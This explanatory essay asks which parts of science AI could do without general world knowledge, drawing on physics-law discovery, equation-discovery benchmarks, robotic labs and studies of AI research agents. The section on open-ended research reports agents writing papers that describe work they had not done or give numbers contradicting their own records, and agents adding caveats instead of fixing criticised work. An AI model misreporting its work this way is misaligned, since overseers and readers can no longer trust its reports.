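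*AI-Newton*'s subtitle describes the system as working "without prior physical knowledge", which is too strong. The data came from simulations that already obeyed Newton's laws. The experiments involved only springs and gravity, so friction never slowed anything down. In everyday life a cart stops soon after people stop pushing it, and it took physicists a very long time to realize that friction is what stops it. Still, the system found the important laws even when Fang and colleagues removed some of the experiments at random, so it did not depend on a few special ones.

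*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) uses data on 308 bodies orbiting the Sun. Its program selected an inverse-square law of attraction, which also held for 31 bodies excluded from the search. It also recovered Kepler's rule that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, with constants correct to within 0.03%. The researchers then combined the results into a formula for the energy of an orbit, which they acknowledge the program did not find as a single expression.

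| System | Data that people supplied | Concepts and structure that people built in |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 170,000 measured structures and large databases of sequences | The geometry of amino acids, a design that favours consistent distances, and a physics program for small corrections |
| AI-Newton | 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes | Types of object, positions, time, algebra, differentiation, and a notation for properties and constants |
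| NestyNet | Daily data on 308 bodies | Accelerations measured relative to the Sun, and the final combination of formulas |

None of this is knowledge about people or everyday life. But people also chose the questions, and they chose ones likely to have a compact answer.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A network trained only to predict might not find the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights from scratch on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' next positions.

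The team then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The network's answers gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

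The network probably failed the test because its original task did not require gravity. Vafa and colleagues' simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Continuing the ellipse was enough to predict the next position, and nothing in the data favored Newton's explanation over Kepler's geometry. A less likely explanation is that the test was impossible, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and so the network could not have inferred it. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit.

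### Two replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained weights, and fitted only a linear formula that estimated the force from the network's internal activity. In unfamiliar solar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The same kind of formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already computed much of what the formula needed to estimate the force.

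The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and the network lost some of its information about distance and speed while learning from them. Symbolic regression on the better estimates found a 1/r² term and an extra term that is not in Newton's law. This is good evidence that the network contained approximate information about the force, but weaker evidence that it used that information to predict orbits, because Internò and colleagues needed the true forces to find the information.

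Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead changed the assumptions built into the network:

- **Space is continuous.** The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and had to learn which were neighbours. The new one received ordinary numbers.
- **Small errors should not grow.** The team added random errors to the positions during training, so the network learned to correct for them.
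- **The near future depends on the recent past.** The network could see only the last two positions.

For a short time step h, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + h² × acceleration.

A network given only two positions can get everything from them except the acceleration, so it has to calculate the effect of gravity. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them instead. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from the networks' internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

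| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that was given 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who judged networks only by their predictions would have chosen the one that learned Kepler's ellipses over the one that learned Newton's forces.

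Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They also gave every star the same gravitational pull. In Vafa's simulations the stars had different masses, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly a particular star attracts its planets. Somebody therefore has to choose an assumption that suits the problem.

Even so, neither reply added general knowledge. Only a suitable test or a few assumptions about space and time had been missing. People may get such assumptions from evolution or from watching and handling moving objects, but a programmer can supply them in a few lines of code.

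### Familiar laws and disguised ones

General language models have an advantage over these networks because their training data includes text about Newton, but this makes it hard to test whether they can discover laws themselves. One standard set of problems involves recovering 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. *LLM-SR* (2024) reports that these equations were much easier for a language model to predict than newly written ones. A search guided by GPT-3.5 often reached a low error on the Feynman equations at the first attempt, which looks more like recall than discovery.

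*LLM-SRBench* (2025) makes known equations harder to recite by rewriting them to solve for a different quantity. For example, Newton's law of gravitation could become a formula for distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). Of the 239 problems, 111 are of this type, according to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026). The others combine known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones.

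*LLM-ACES* (2026) disguises problems in another way, by replacing terms that reveal the subject with labels such as x₀ and x₁. Its language model exactly recovered 31 of the 120 Feynman equations and 17 of 63 equations for systems that change over time. The researchers interpret these exact matches as a sign of recall. They may be right, but a good search would also recover simple equations exactly. Comparing results on named and disguised versions of the same problem is a better test of recall.

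Researchers can also change the laws themselves. In one simulated world from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), space is two-dimensional, gravity weakens as 1/r, and a constant force pushes everything north. An agent found the 1/r law and gave the textbook reason, that in two dimensions the field spreads around a circle, whose circumference grows in proportion to r. But it missed the northward force and scored 4 out of 10 for its explanation. Remembered physics helped the agent with the familiar part of this world, but may have made it less likely to look for anything else. *MaD Physics* (2026) includes stranger changes, such as objects that are harder to accelerate in some directions than in others.

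These tests mostly involve specialist knowledge. An agent can know how fields spread in two dimensions without knowing anything about people, so a developer could in principle keep physics textbooks in the training data and leave out most other text.

### Whether laboratory skill requires a body

Experiments are a different matter if, as some philosophers and sociologists think, scientists cannot write down how to do them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that much of science depends on such tacit skill. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while moving at speed v has to steer along a curve of radius

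R = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi thought that scientists learn to handle instruments and recognise good results in much the same way, by working alongside someone who already can.

The sociologist Harry Collins found evidence for this in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded with published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser. One important detail was the length of an electrical lead, which some builders got right by copying a working design without realising that the length mattered.

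However, once somebody noticed that the length mattered, anyone could write it down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes such accidental gaps from skills that depend on the human body and from knowledge people get by belonging to a community. He thought that machines could in principle replace the bodily skills, and that the harder problem was social knowledge, such as a sense of which results other scientists will find convincing.

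### Laboratories run by AI

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses a mixture of cell components instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. Six rounds over six months produced roughly 150,000 data points. According to R&D World, the cost fell to $422 per gram, from the $698 that a leading research group had reported. The yield rose by 27%.

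Shetty explains in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the automated system designed, ran and interpreted the experiments. But she told R&D World that people chose the overall direction and set the constraints. The problem suited a machine unusually well because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the many ingredients interact in ways that are hard to guess, and a robotic laboratory can test thousands of mixtures in the time a human team might test dozens.

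This result counts against the claim that experiments need human hands. The robots sense and act on physical things, so this is not science without a body, but the body can be a machine quite unlike a person and separate from the system that does the reasoning. Engineers had also turned the necessary skills into procedures for the robots beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about A-Lab, an earlier laboratory for making new materials, which combined robots with databases and recipes extracted from published papers. Language models make such laboratories more flexible, but the engineering is still necessary.

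People still have to deal with breakdowns. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on robotic laboratories that work around the clock, and the title suggests that at least some repairs need expertise but not a person at the bench. Machines may also learn part of that expertise through practice. The laboratory agent in *LabEvolver* (2026) stores experience from its own physical work and uses it later, without changes to the model's weights. This is close to how Polanyi thought apprentices learn, except that the agent has no master to learn from.

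A robotic laboratory can also work without a general language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a mobile robot chemist that, in 2020, tested light-driven catalysts for many days with almost no human help. People selected the ingredients, and a statistical program used the results so far to choose which mixtures to try next. So at least this kind of experimental work does not need a system with broad knowledge of the world.

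Researchers have since used language models to automate more of the work. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes Eve, a robot scientist that identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. Eve is an older drug-development machine that researchers have updated with general language models. It also had a very large collection of specialist information on yeast genes, metabolism and past research, so its success does not show how much the models' general knowledge contributed.

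However, a robot's measurements cannot show why a mixture worked. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that an agent can follow a correct procedure, obtain a real result and still attach an invented explanation to it. To test the explanation, somebody has to design another experiment for which it and rival explanations predict different results.

### Research that a program cannot mark

AI has advanced fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. Mathematics is mostly in the first group because checking a proof takes almost no resources. But in biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*).

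Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

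The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed ideas much like the human researchers' ideas, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. A second model had nearly all the same problems, though developers have since released stronger models.

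Later studies found similar weaknesses:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement.
- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reports on 135 follow-up papers that agents wrote in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.
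- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed political-science studies better than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These failures seem to come from poor judgement about which questions are worth asking and when the evidence is good enough. Developers find such judgement hard to train because no program can reliably reward it. General knowledge may be necessary for it but is not sufficient. All the agents used models with broad training, so a lack of general knowledge cannot explain why they failed. A lack of hands also cannot explain the failures in machine-learning research, because that work takes place entirely on computers.

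### Which parts of science could be separate

| Part of the work | Separable from general knowledge? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a quantity in a well-measured field | Yes | AlphaFold 2 did it without general text |
| Finding a formula that relates chosen variables | Largely | It takes only basic concepts once people have chosen the variables |
| Improving a recipe in a robotic laboratory | Yes, once people have chosen the ingredients and the goal | A robot chemist did it in 2020 with a statistical search program and no general model |
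| Explaining a result | Sometimes | Specialist knowledge may be enough in physics, but not where human behaviour affects the data |
| Choosing questions and judging evidence | Not on present evidence | Even models with broad knowledge do it poorly |

The sciences that look easiest to separate from general knowledge of the world, such as orbital mechanics and protein structure, have plenty of accurate measurements and a subject that does not include people. Medicine is much harder to separate, even with an enormous amount of data, because the data depend on what doctors and patients do.

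Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients, so 80 of 100 treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20 of 100 untreated patients. On average, 33 of the treated patients die, compared with 18 of the untreated. A system given only records of treatments and deaths would conclude that the drug kills people, and more records of the same kind would make it more confident. Someone who knows how doctors choose treatments would suspect the mistake at once.

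An experiment can replace that knowledge. If researchers assign the drug at random, the two groups will have a similar mix of severe and mild cases, and the researchers can measure its benefit without a theory of how doctors behave. But people have to run the trial, persuade patients to take part and notice when they stop taking the drug. A narrow system could analyse the results, but the researchers would still supply most of the knowledge about people.

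For the safety proposals, this means that a model trained only on science is more plausible as a tool for prediction and analysis than as an independent scientist. Not knowing about people would also be a less complete safeguard for such a model than it is for a prover. A model that knows only biology cannot plan to deceive anyone, but it might still help a person design a dangerous virus, which is why Evo 2's developers left some viral genomes out of its training data.
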